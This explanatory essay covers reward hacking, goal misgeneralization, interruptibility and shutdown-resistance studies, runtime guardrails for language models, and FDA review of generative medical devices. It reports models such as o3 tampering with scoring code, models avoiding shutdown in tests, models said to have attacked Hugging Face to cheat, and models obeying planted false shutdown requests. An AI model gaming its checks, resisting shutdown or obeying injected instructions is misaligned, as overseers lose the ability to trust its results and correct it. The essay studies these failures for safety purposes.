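In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

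DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping does no harm if designers give each position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pay the agent

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), any loop earns nothing, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The boat's targets paid out every time, so it could earn points forever by circling.

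In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a minimal version of the race, along with other safety problems, on grids of at most ten cells by ten. Each world has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points for each arrow tile it enters clockwise, while the hidden score counts its net progress around the track. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to step back and forth on an arrow tile. Leike and colleagues proposed such worlds as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that fails in them is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated, but warned that passing would not prove an agent safe.

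The closest counterpart in language models is cheating on programming tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes tampered with the scoring or looked up the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR found this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, at least 43 times as often on another set, and in every run of one task. METR suggests that cheating was more common in the second set partly because the model could read the whole scoring program.

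Language models therefore failed in the same way as the game-playing agents, and for the same general reason. The score was an imperfect measure of what people wanted, and training strengthened whatever raised it. The failure rate did not carry over, and it varied even for one model between two sets of tasks.

METR also points out that the boat agent, unlike o3, had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it answered no all ten times, although it reliably answered yes on some other tasks. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so METR infers that the model had learned to cheat during training and continued to do so in similar situations.

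This difference matters for the remedy. In 2016 OpenAI suggested that agents might learn from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games that would give them some common sense about what a race is for. Language models have had plenty of all three, since they learn from human writing and people's ratings, but they still cheat. Instructions didn't help much either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, the increase may be due to chance.

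Newer models still try to cheat. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models cheat more often.

One remedy from the boat race, repairing the scoring, also applies to language models. Rogero finds general agreement that tests which are harder to exploit reduce cheating, though capable models find other ways to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The boat agent could not have shown this effect because it could only steer a boat. Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers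 tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to cheat against instructions. This remedy has no counterpart in the game because it requires a system that can read instructions, and Anthropic recommends it only as one safeguard among several.

### The agent that went right

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward, unlike the boat's, is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

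This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. It requires training varied enough to produce robust abilities, and a proxy goal (here, moving right) that matches the true goal during training but not afterwards.

The failure may not show in the agent's success rate, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

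*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can leave such a proxy in place if situations that separate it from the true goal are rare enough. The idea is easy to see with averages. If a share $\varepsilon$ of training levels separate the two goals, and following the proxy loses at most $L$ points in each of them, then

$$\text{average loss from following the proxy} \le \varepsilon L$$

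If the coin is worth 10 points and one level in a thousand separates the proxy from the intended goal, following the proxy loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training can get within 0.01 points of the best average without removing the proxy. The paper's remedy is to minimise the largest shortfall on any level instead of the average. A simpler remedy is to add more levels that separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

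The evidence from language models is more limited. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an older case in which DeepMind's Gopher asked needless questions while evaluating arithmetic expressions, even when it already had every number. A 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, summarised by Rogero, is a closer parallel. The researchers created conflicts between what people wanted and what the grading program would reward, much as Langosco and colleagues had separated the coin from the end of the level. They found that o3 favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training progressed.

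This shows that a language model can also pursue something that usually accompanies what people want, instead of what they want. But the cause is somewhat different, since the CoinRun agent learned something other than what its reward measured, while o3 seems to have learned to pursue the reward itself, more like the boat. The remedy is also harder to apply to a language model, which may have learned many proxies that nobody has thought to test, whereas moving a coin is easy once someone suspects that the agent is just running right.

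In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to one way of extending such worries to language models. A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad argues that, on this assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes would have no more reason to leave an albino snake alone than to steal it. Language models do much better because they learn general concepts such as theft.

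That is a good argument against the theorem's assumption, but the CoinRun result doesn't depend on that assumption. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn, not to choose among goals at random. And having the right concept doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, as o3's admissions show. Predicting which goal an agent will pursue is still difficult, even for small agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates how to tell, from an agent's training history, which of two objects it will go for in a new environment.

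### A theorem about interruptions

In another of the gridworlds, the agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so an interruption makes it miss out on the 50 points. A button on a slightly longer route disables the interruptions. A2C learned to press it, but Rainbow did not.

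A theorem had predicted this difference. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), start from the problem that an agent may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Suppose it can earn 0.9 points per step in one room or 1 point per step in another, where the operator interrupts it half the time, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
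\text{staying in the first room: } & \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.5} = 1.8 \\
\text{second room, no interruptions: } & \frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2 \\
\text{second room, with interruptions: } & \text{at most } 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.5} = 1.75
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent that takes interruptions into account will stay in places where the operator never stops it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, no matter how often people have interrupted it before.

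Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning, the method behind Rainbow, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

A related method called Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the next action actually taken. If the operator forces a bad action, Sarsa lowers the estimated value of the steps that led there, whereas Q-learning still uses the value of the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless its update uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

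Their proof for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa has several assumptions, and a language-model agent meets few of them:

| Assumption | Does a language-model agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The reward is correct for the task | Often not, as the cheating on programming tasks shows |
| Rewards have upper and lower limits | Usually |
| There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any one to any other | No, because it can't always undo a deleted file or a sent email |
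| The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often | No, because most long conversations happen only once |
| Learning continues indefinitely, in steps that shrink at a suitable rate | No, because developers usually fix the model before releasing it |
| The agent learns by Q-learning or the corrected Sarsa | Usually not, because developers adjust the model's choices directly |
| An interruption overrides the agent's action | Yes if the operator stops the program, but no if the operator sends a message asking the agent to stop |

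The agent must also ignore some interruptions at first, so that they don't prevent it from exploring, and ignore fewer and fewer over time. A second proof by Orseau and Armstrong doesn't require a finite world, but it applies to an idealised agent that no computer could run. They leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's choices directly can easily be made safe. A2C uses such a method, so the gridworld agent that pressed the button is closer to a language model in this respect than the one that left it alone.

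Language models might not resist interruption even though they don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Rainbow doesn't strictly meet them either, because it uses a neural network and trained for only a million steps. It still behaved as the theorem predicted once Leike and colleagues made it record the actions it was forced to take. A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model that has never been interrupted can read a shutdown notice and work out that it won't be able to finish its task.

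### Language models told to stop

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether language models would avoid shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

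Sceptics think the resemblance to the gridworld is superficial. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model let the shutdown happen immediately in 7% of runs. This rose to 84% when the prompt told it in advance to comply, and to all 1,000 runs when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. It still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced. The same wording worked in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini. In a third of the original failures, Gemini had raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Thorstad adds that in Palisade's study nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, and that most of the persistent resistance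 came from one model.

Critics in the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post reply that a survival drive was never the main worry. They argue that being switched off gets in the way of almost any task, so an agent that pursues tasks has a reason to avoid it, and a clearer prompt removes that reason in only one case. In one of the post's own experiments, all three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths. This is evidence against a survival drive, but it also fits the critics' argument, because it is what one would expect if the models had resisted because shutdown interfered with their task, as it did for A2C. In terms of comparative process tracing, the two kinds of agent may share the stage that matters, even though they differ at most others.

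A defender of the post answered that the problem is much easier to manage if people can set an agent's priorities with a sentence than if the agent has fixed goals of its own. Language models have this advantage over A2C agents, which nobody could instruct. The size of the advantage depends on whether clear instructions work reliably.

Other researchers have tried to remove the motive in training. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues taught gridworld agents to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, without preferring a longer or shorter run. The method worked in those gridworlds, but Thorstad objects that if a short run offered 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent would still choose the short run half the time and collect about 50 coins on average.

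*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of clear instructions on more realistic work. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents' work and gave seven models a tool for checking that a request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one software benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model on any of the three was 11.7%. These rates are far below Palisade's, but the tests required different things of the models, so the gap doesn't show that models have improved.

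In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Doubt about who was asking can't explain those failures. Some agents wrote that they had unfinished work. But some failures were less serious than they look, because in nearly a fifth of the failures that the researchers classified in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

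Biyani and colleagues also found that a language model can obey false shutdown requests, a problem that could not arise in the gridworld because every interruption there is legitimate. Without the checking tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests that the researchers had planted in files and query results, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which resisted genuine requests most often on one of the benchmarks, stopped for none. In the gridworld, an agent that never resists interruption is behaving correctly. A language model that obeyed every shutdown request it read would do equally well on that test, but anyone who could add text to its input could shut it down.

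## Can fixed rules around a generative model preserve an earlier safety result?

Nobody can list everything a language model might write, but its operator can control which outputs reach people. Engineers have long treated unreliable components this way. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a simple, verified controller takes over whenever a more capable but unverified one approaches the edge of the system's safe range. Aerospace engineers have used this design in flight control and spacecraft.

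Fixed rules are attractive for a charity whose chatbot keeps changing, because the safety argument would be about the rules, and the charity could replace the model without redoing that argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is justified. For a chatbot, it depends mostly on whether the rules limit the model to outputs that people have already approved or are used to judge new text.

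### Choosing from approved outputs

Suppose the charity gives the language model its 300 stored messages and lets it only choose which one to send. If none of the messages recommends stopping drinking overnight, no caller can get that advice, however badly the model chooses. This restores the charity's old guarantee, which would still hold with a different model.

Wan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\hat{A}$ be the set of outputs that the gate permits, fixed before the gate looks at the model's choice. Then

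$$\max_{\text{all models}} P(\text{the model sends a harmful output}) = P(\hat{A} \text{ contains a harmful output})$$

Even the worst possible model could do no more than send a harmful output whenever the gate permitted one, so the right-hand side doesn't depend on the model. The theorem requires that the model have no other way to reach the caller, and small design choices can violate this. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe Ana, a chatbot for caregivers that retrieves answers from an expert-curated library and has GPT-3.5 rephrase them, so its users can read sentences that no expert approved.

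A model can also pass data to a fixed calculation. In *DiAbot*, a dementia screening tool, a language model interviews the patient and turns the answers into sub-scores, and a decision tree computes the stage of dementia from them. *LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults* proposes something similar for respiratory infections, with a model structuring what caregivers report and a rule-based engine doing the triage. Earlier evidence that the tree or the engine handles its inputs correctly still applies. But a wrong sub-score can produce a wrong stage, so earlier evidence of accuracy for patients applies only if the model fills in the scores correctly.

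The stored messages have the same weakness, because a harmless sentence can be harmful to a particular caller. Suppose two callers write that they feel rough today, one with a hangover and the other in withdrawal. The gate permits an encouraging message to the hungover caller with probability at least $1-\beta$. If the two callers' messages differ so little that no test of them can come out positive more than $\delta$ more often for one than for the other, the gate must permit encouragement to the caller in withdrawal with probability at least $1-\beta-\delta$. Calling that error $\alpha$ gives the limit that Wan and colleagues prove:

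$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If hungover callers and callers in withdrawal type the same words, $\delta$ is 0, and a gate that allows encouragement for 90% of the hungover callers also allows it for at least 90% of those in withdrawal. The bot has to ask another question to tell the two groups apart.

Even so, this design makes good use of the old trial, because the model sends only messages from the script and so none is of an unknown type. In the earlier withdrawal example, a model that only selected stored messages could match the generative bot's harm rate of 1.10%, below the script's 1.35%, if it recognised withdrawal as often as that bot did. The charity would still need to assume that callers react to a stored message the same way whichever system picks it.

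### A filter built from a scripted agent's logs

A scripted system's logs can help to build a filter for agents that act through software tools. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) used a scripted agent's logs to make a filter and then ran language models with that filter in place.

They describe the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is inside a protected directory. They also sort its actions into a short list of types, one of which stops the task and hands over to a person. The logs give estimates of how often each action leads from one situation to another. The filter's designers then calculate a bound on the probability of irreversible harm within $k$ steps of situation $s$:

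$$\bar{V}_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar{V}_{k-1}(s')$$

$D(s)$ is the list of actions that the filter permits, and maximising over it accounts for the worst possible model. $C_{s,a}$ contains all the probabilities consistent with the logs, and maximising over it accounts for the worst way the software might respond. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, $C_{s,a}$ includes every possible result, so missing data loosen the bound and don't make the system look safer than it is.

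Baheri and Wei observed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes with seven agents, six of which used language models. If the episodes were independent, the rule of three puts the rate of unsafe outcomes below about 0.3%. The certificate's bound can be much looser. Suppose there are 20 combinations of situation and action, each with two possible results, and the designers want 95% confidence. By Baheri and Wei's formula, an action that never caused harm in 1,000 logged uses could still cause it up to 5.8% of the time. After 100,000 harmless uses, the bound would be 0.6%. It is zero only when the designers already know that the action can't cause harm.

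The method assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it. This is easier to believe of a file system, which deletes a file whichever program sends the command, than of callers, who would have to react to a message in the same way whichever bot sent it. The recorded facts must also capture everything relevant about the past. If unrecorded history can shift the probabilities by one percentage point at each step, the bound for a 20-step task rises by up to 20 points. Conversations would probably violate this condition badly, because a caller's reaction depends on what both sides have already written.

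### How much gets past a screen

If the charity wants the model to write its own replies, it needs a classifier to judge each draft, as Woebot's guardrails did. Suppose 1 draft in 1,000 is unsafe and the screen catches 80% of unsafe drafts. Then

$$0.001 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.0002$$

so 1 reply in 5,000 is unsafe. That is a fivefold improvement, but the old claim that the bot never gives a certain kind of advice has become a claim about frequency. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a gate for changes to cloud-computing systems, makes a similar distinction. Software can strictly enforce the rule that nothing proceeds without approval, but whether the approval was correct remains a matter of probability.

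The 80% is itself a test result that may not transfer. Suppose the screen's developers tested it mostly on blatant examples, while the model's own mistakes are mostly subtle:

| Kind of unsafe draft | Share caught | Share of the test set | Share of the model's unsafe drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 95% | 75% | 10% |
| Subtle | 35% | 25% | 90% |

The screen catches 80% of the test set but only 41% of the model's own mistakes, so about 1 reply in 1,700 is unsafe and gets through, instead of 1 in 5,000. Such a mismatch is likely because training that removes a model's blatant mistakes leaves the subtle ones. A leak rate measured with one model also doesn't apply to its replacement, which may make different mistakes even if it makes no more of them.

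The problem is worse if the screen and the model have the same weaknesses. *GURU* notes that the main worry about simultaneous failure in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault that every identical copy shares, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A language model that checks drafts from a closely related model may misjudge the same cases that the other model got wrong.

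The operator must also decide what happens after a rejection. Many systems ask the model for another draft, which is usually safe. But some questions may lead the model to give an unsafe answer every time. A screen that misses 20% of unsafe drafts would then let one through within five attempts 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$), if its errors were independent. Wan and colleagues give the example of a 5% error rate, which grows to 40% over ten attempts. Extra attempts do not raise the risk if the screen makes the same judgement every time. The charity could avoid the problem by sending a stored message after the first rejection.

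### One clinical layer around four models

In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) put the same layer of rules and classifiers around four models. Limbic, the company that sells the layer, led the study. Before a message reaches the model, the layer screens it for risk, estimates the person's state of mind and builds a tightly constrained prompt. After the model drafts a reply, the layer checks whether the draft is safe and follows the instructions.

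The study randomly assigned 227 people to a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a model alone, or the same kind of model inside the layer. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT competence, without knowing who or what had conducted each session. *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026), an article by the consultancy Innolitics, reports a mean rating of 4.5 for models inside the layer and 3.2 for models alone. The layered models also scored higher than the human therapists.

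The four models' scores differed when the models worked alone but were closer together inside the layer. This is good evidence that much of the rated skill came from the layer, and that anyone who had to replace one of these models with another would see little change in the average rating.

The study provides much weaker evidence about rare failures. If it divided its participants evenly, each model conducted only about 19 sessions inside the layer. Even if a model produced no dangerous replies in those sessions, by the rule of three they could still occur in up to 16% of its sessions. The participants also reported no risk of harming themselves, so their sessions provide little evidence about how the models compare in a crisis.

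Innolitics lists how well some of the layer's components did on fixed datasets:

| Component | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Detects attempts to get around the rules, or off-topic messages | 0.84 |
| Detects harmful or legally impermissible replies | 0.73 |
| Detects risk of suicide or of abuse to others | 0.69 |
| Judges whether a reply continues the treatment | 0.59 |

An F1 score combines precision $p$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $r$, the share of real cases that the component catches:

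$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

The share of risky messages that a detector misses depends on its recall, which can't be determined from F1 alone. A detector with an F1 of 0.69 might catch every risky message while about half its alarms were false, or it might raise no false alarms and catch only 53% of risky messages. For a crisis detector, the first setting would be sensible and the second dangerous. The reported dataset sizes also seem to include examples that Limbic used to tune the components.

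High ratings for a single session don't show that patients get better. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports Limbic's randomised trial of its own generative app. In the trial, the app was 2.4 times as engaging as digital workbooks, but the two were equally effective over six weeks.

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its app. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports a recovery rate of 51.7% for users with the most exposure to the layer and 32.8% for those with less. But Limbic did not randomise exposure. The layer does most during structured therapy sessions and least during open conversation, and people who work through structured sessions may be more determined to recover. Confounding could therefore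 explain some or all of the gap.

A more direct test is to keep a treatment that is known to work and let AI supply only part of it. *AI or human?* (Stockholm University, 2026) found that people in an online CBT programme for social anxiety expected to improve more with a human therapist's feedback, but their anxiety fell almost as much with feedback from AI. This suggests that AI can replace one component of an established treatment while preserving most of its benefit for patients' symptoms.

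### The same safeguards on thirteen systems

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, tested whether safeguards designed for one model would help others. They first ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, through 24 scenarios with simulated tools and found four failures. They then added a firewall that labels tool output as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it. They also added a gate that blocks high-risk actions, such as sending messages, as if those actions were awaiting a person's approval. Failures fell to one, and the model did not start refusing legitimate requests.

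They then applied both safeguards, unchanged, to 13 other systems in 100 scenarios. The score is the share of scenarios that a system failed, weighted by severity:

| System | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.462 | 0.443 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.481 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.587 | 0.358 |

All 13 models improved. Scores fell by at least 39% for 12 of them, but by only 4% for Qwen3-32B. Qi and colleagues explain that Qwen3-32B failed mostly when users directly asked it to disclose information or to discriminate, whereas the firewall deals with instructions hidden in documents. The firewall worked on other models only where they had the fault it was designed for.

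The scoring rule may also be part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues count an attempt at a forbidden action as a failure even if the gate blocks it. The gate can stop Qwen3-32B from sending a confidential file as reliably as it stops any other system, but the score improves only if the model stops trying. The test therefore mainly measures how the safeguards changed the models' behaviour, which varies by model, and largely leaves out the protection the gate provides for any model.

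The safeguards also changed how the models ranked. GLM-5 was the safest without them but only fourth with them, while GPT-oss-120B went from third worst to a perfect score. A charity that chose a model by its safety score without safeguards could therefore choose the wrong one to use with them. These results come from one simulated environment, where Qi and colleagues also designed the safeguards, so they show that the safeguards transfer between models but not that they transfer to other kinds of work.

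### What tighter rules cost

A filter that permits only stopping meets any safety limit, as Baheri and Wei point out, but it is useless. Their method therefore starts by forbidding the actions whose removal reduces risk most for the least loss to the task.

Screens have a similar drawback. Suppose the screen that catches 80% of unsafe drafts also rejects 2% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, it stops 80 unsafe ones and 1,998 safe ones. If the charity replaces each rejected draft with a stock message, about 25 callers get an unnecessary stock message for every unsafe reply the screen prevents. The bot will seem to have misunderstood those callers, just as the script used to. A stock message can also do harm if it replaces a draft that told someone in withdrawal to see a doctor.

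In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024) had 43 people try four chatbots for changing health habits, which differed in how much freedom they had. The rule-based bot asked 99% of the therapeutic questions that experts had written, a language model with the script in its prompt asked 96%, and a language model without the script asked 13%. Participants rated the model with the script higher than the rule-based bot for empathy and engagement. One participant complained that the rule-based bot gave "no flexibility in what I could talk about".

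A model can follow a script closely without seeming as rigid as a scripted bot. But a prompt doesn't restrict what the model can write, and the 96% figure counts only the approved questions it asked, leaving out the unapproved text it wrote between them. Participants used the bots for only one 30-minute session.

The drawbacks of a strict layer may grow as models improve. Innolitics notes that a device may not gain a newer model's abilities automatically, because the surrounding layer still limits what the model can do. If the charity's next model were better at recognising withdrawal, a keyword rule that intercepted messages before they reached the model would still miss "cant stop shakng".

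## When do regulators accept evidence from a rule-based predecessor?

In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can often rely on an older device's record. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the company argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate device, one already legally on the market. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees, the company can sell the product, often without a clinical trial.

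The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that fails this comparison needs a De Novo request if its risk is low to moderate, or premarket approval if its risk is high.

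The condition about different questions is a rough legal test of transportability. When a dose calculator moves from a glucose meter to a phone, the main question is still whether it gives the right dose, and the old calculator provides a standard for answering it. But if the new version can also write its own medical advice, that advice can't be judged against the old calculator.

### The FDA's doubts about generative devices

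In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisers, the FDA considered a generative device with the same intended use as a non-generative predicate. The agency thought it likely that the generative device "could be found" to have different technology that raised different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device with that finding would fail the 510(k) test, but the wording is cautious and the paper set no policy.

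One reason was that a generative device may go beyond its intended use. Software meant to summarise a consultation could add a diagnosis that the doctor never made. The FDA also imagined an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs, which it would normally treat as too low-risk to regulate actively. A generative version with the same description might go on to recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice.

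The other reasons concerned evidence. Nobody can test every input to a system that accepts free text, and a small change in phrasing may change the answer. Many companies also build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and can alter, so they may not know what is in it or when it changes. These are the problems of overlap and treatment versions discussed earlier.

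### An insulin calculator that patients can talk to

Thirteen months later, the FDA cleared an app with a conversational interface. UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older system in which patients enter glucose readings on a keypad or transfer them from a meter, and receive their next dose. The FDA (2025) found the two substantially equivalent on 23 December 2025, in a clearance numbered K253281. UpDoc's main functions work like this:

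| Function | What determines the result |
|---|---|
| Type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose target, rule for adjusting the dose | The clinician's choices, made in advance |
| Next dose | A calculation that follows the clinician's plan |
| Response to a symptom that the plan covers | The plan, which may change the dose or lock the system and send the patient for medical attention |
| Response to any other new symptom | An automatic lock and an instruction to seek medical attention |
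| Recording of glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken | What the patient types or says, or data from a connected device |

The conversational part, which the company calls the UpDoc Agent, collects this information by voice or chat and passes on the instructions. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company tested the software and its cybersecurity and showed that patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely, but ran no clinical trial.

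The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make without a new submission, such as adding languages, insulin products and ways of entering data. But every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, and readings imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

UpDoc uses a conversational system to feed what patients report into a fixed dose calculation. The question about the calculation is much the same as it was for d-Nav, so comparing the two is reasonable. But UpDoc can also transcribe or interpret a patient's report incorrectly, and a correct calculation will then give the wrong dose.

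If a test of 1,000 spoken readings found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about one wrong reading a year for a patient who reports daily. UpDoc's default safeguard limits each adjustment to 20%, so a single error could raise a 40-unit dose to no more than 48 units. Three such errors in a row could raise it to 69 units if the clinician's maximum allowed it. A run of errors is plausible if, for example, the system regularly mishears one patient's accent. The FDA's public documents give no error rate for voice or chat.

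### Claims that go beyond the clearance

In its launch announcement, UpDoc (2026) called its product the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models" and described a platform that adjusts medications, facilitates lab orders and coordinates with care teams. The FDA's clearance covers insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes and the related safety messages. Neither the FDA's decision summary nor the company's summary mentions lab orders or a language model.

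A government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative ones. This seems to contradict UpDoc's claim. Both statements could be true if the FDA treats UpDoc's conversation as a way of entering data, because the agency's 2024 paper counts a device as generative only when generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. Alternatively, UpDoc may have added or changed a language model after the review. Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), initially raised a third possibility, that the announcement concerned a newer clearance not yet in the FDA's public database.

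In its announcement, UpDoc also mentions a clinical trial its founders led at Stanford. Innolitics reports that this trial of a voice-based insulin system ended in December 2022, and that UpDoc first publicly described a product with language models in January 2024. If the trial's system had no language model, citing the trial as evidence for the current product requires the same inference as citing the helpline's old trial for its upgraded bot.

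UpDoc is therefore a better precedent for keeping the evidence about a fixed calculation when a company changes how patients enter their data than for applying evidence from scripted advice to generated advice, which it supports only weakly.

### What advisers want from a therapy chatbot

A therapy chatbot has no such calculation at its core, since the conversation is the treatment. It also has few possible predicate devices. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

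In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about an imaginary prescription chatbot, built on a language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members wanted:

- participants who resemble patients in ordinary use;
- outcomes suited to the condition and to the people using the device;
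- analyses that take account of adverse events and false negatives;
- a better comparison than a waiting list, which they thought might not be ideal.

The committee was more cautious about over-the-counter versions that would diagnose people without a clinician. It wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period. Members also said it might be important to show that such a device performs as well as one with human involvement. For children and adolescents, they called for large controlled trials and a device developed for each age group.

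The Tessa and Therabot trials would not meet these standards because they used waiting-list controls, and the Woebot trial would not because the company ran it. Nothing in the FDA's summary suggests that the committee would accept a trial of a scripted predecessor instead, though the committee's advice does not bind the FDA.

### Benchmarks first, monitoring later

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

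The FDA's discussion paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high even if the device only provides information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). UpDoc gives this kind of advice, yet it reached the market without a clinical trial because it had a suitable predicate. Judging a device by its risk can therefore call for a different amount of evidence than judging it by its similarity to an older product.

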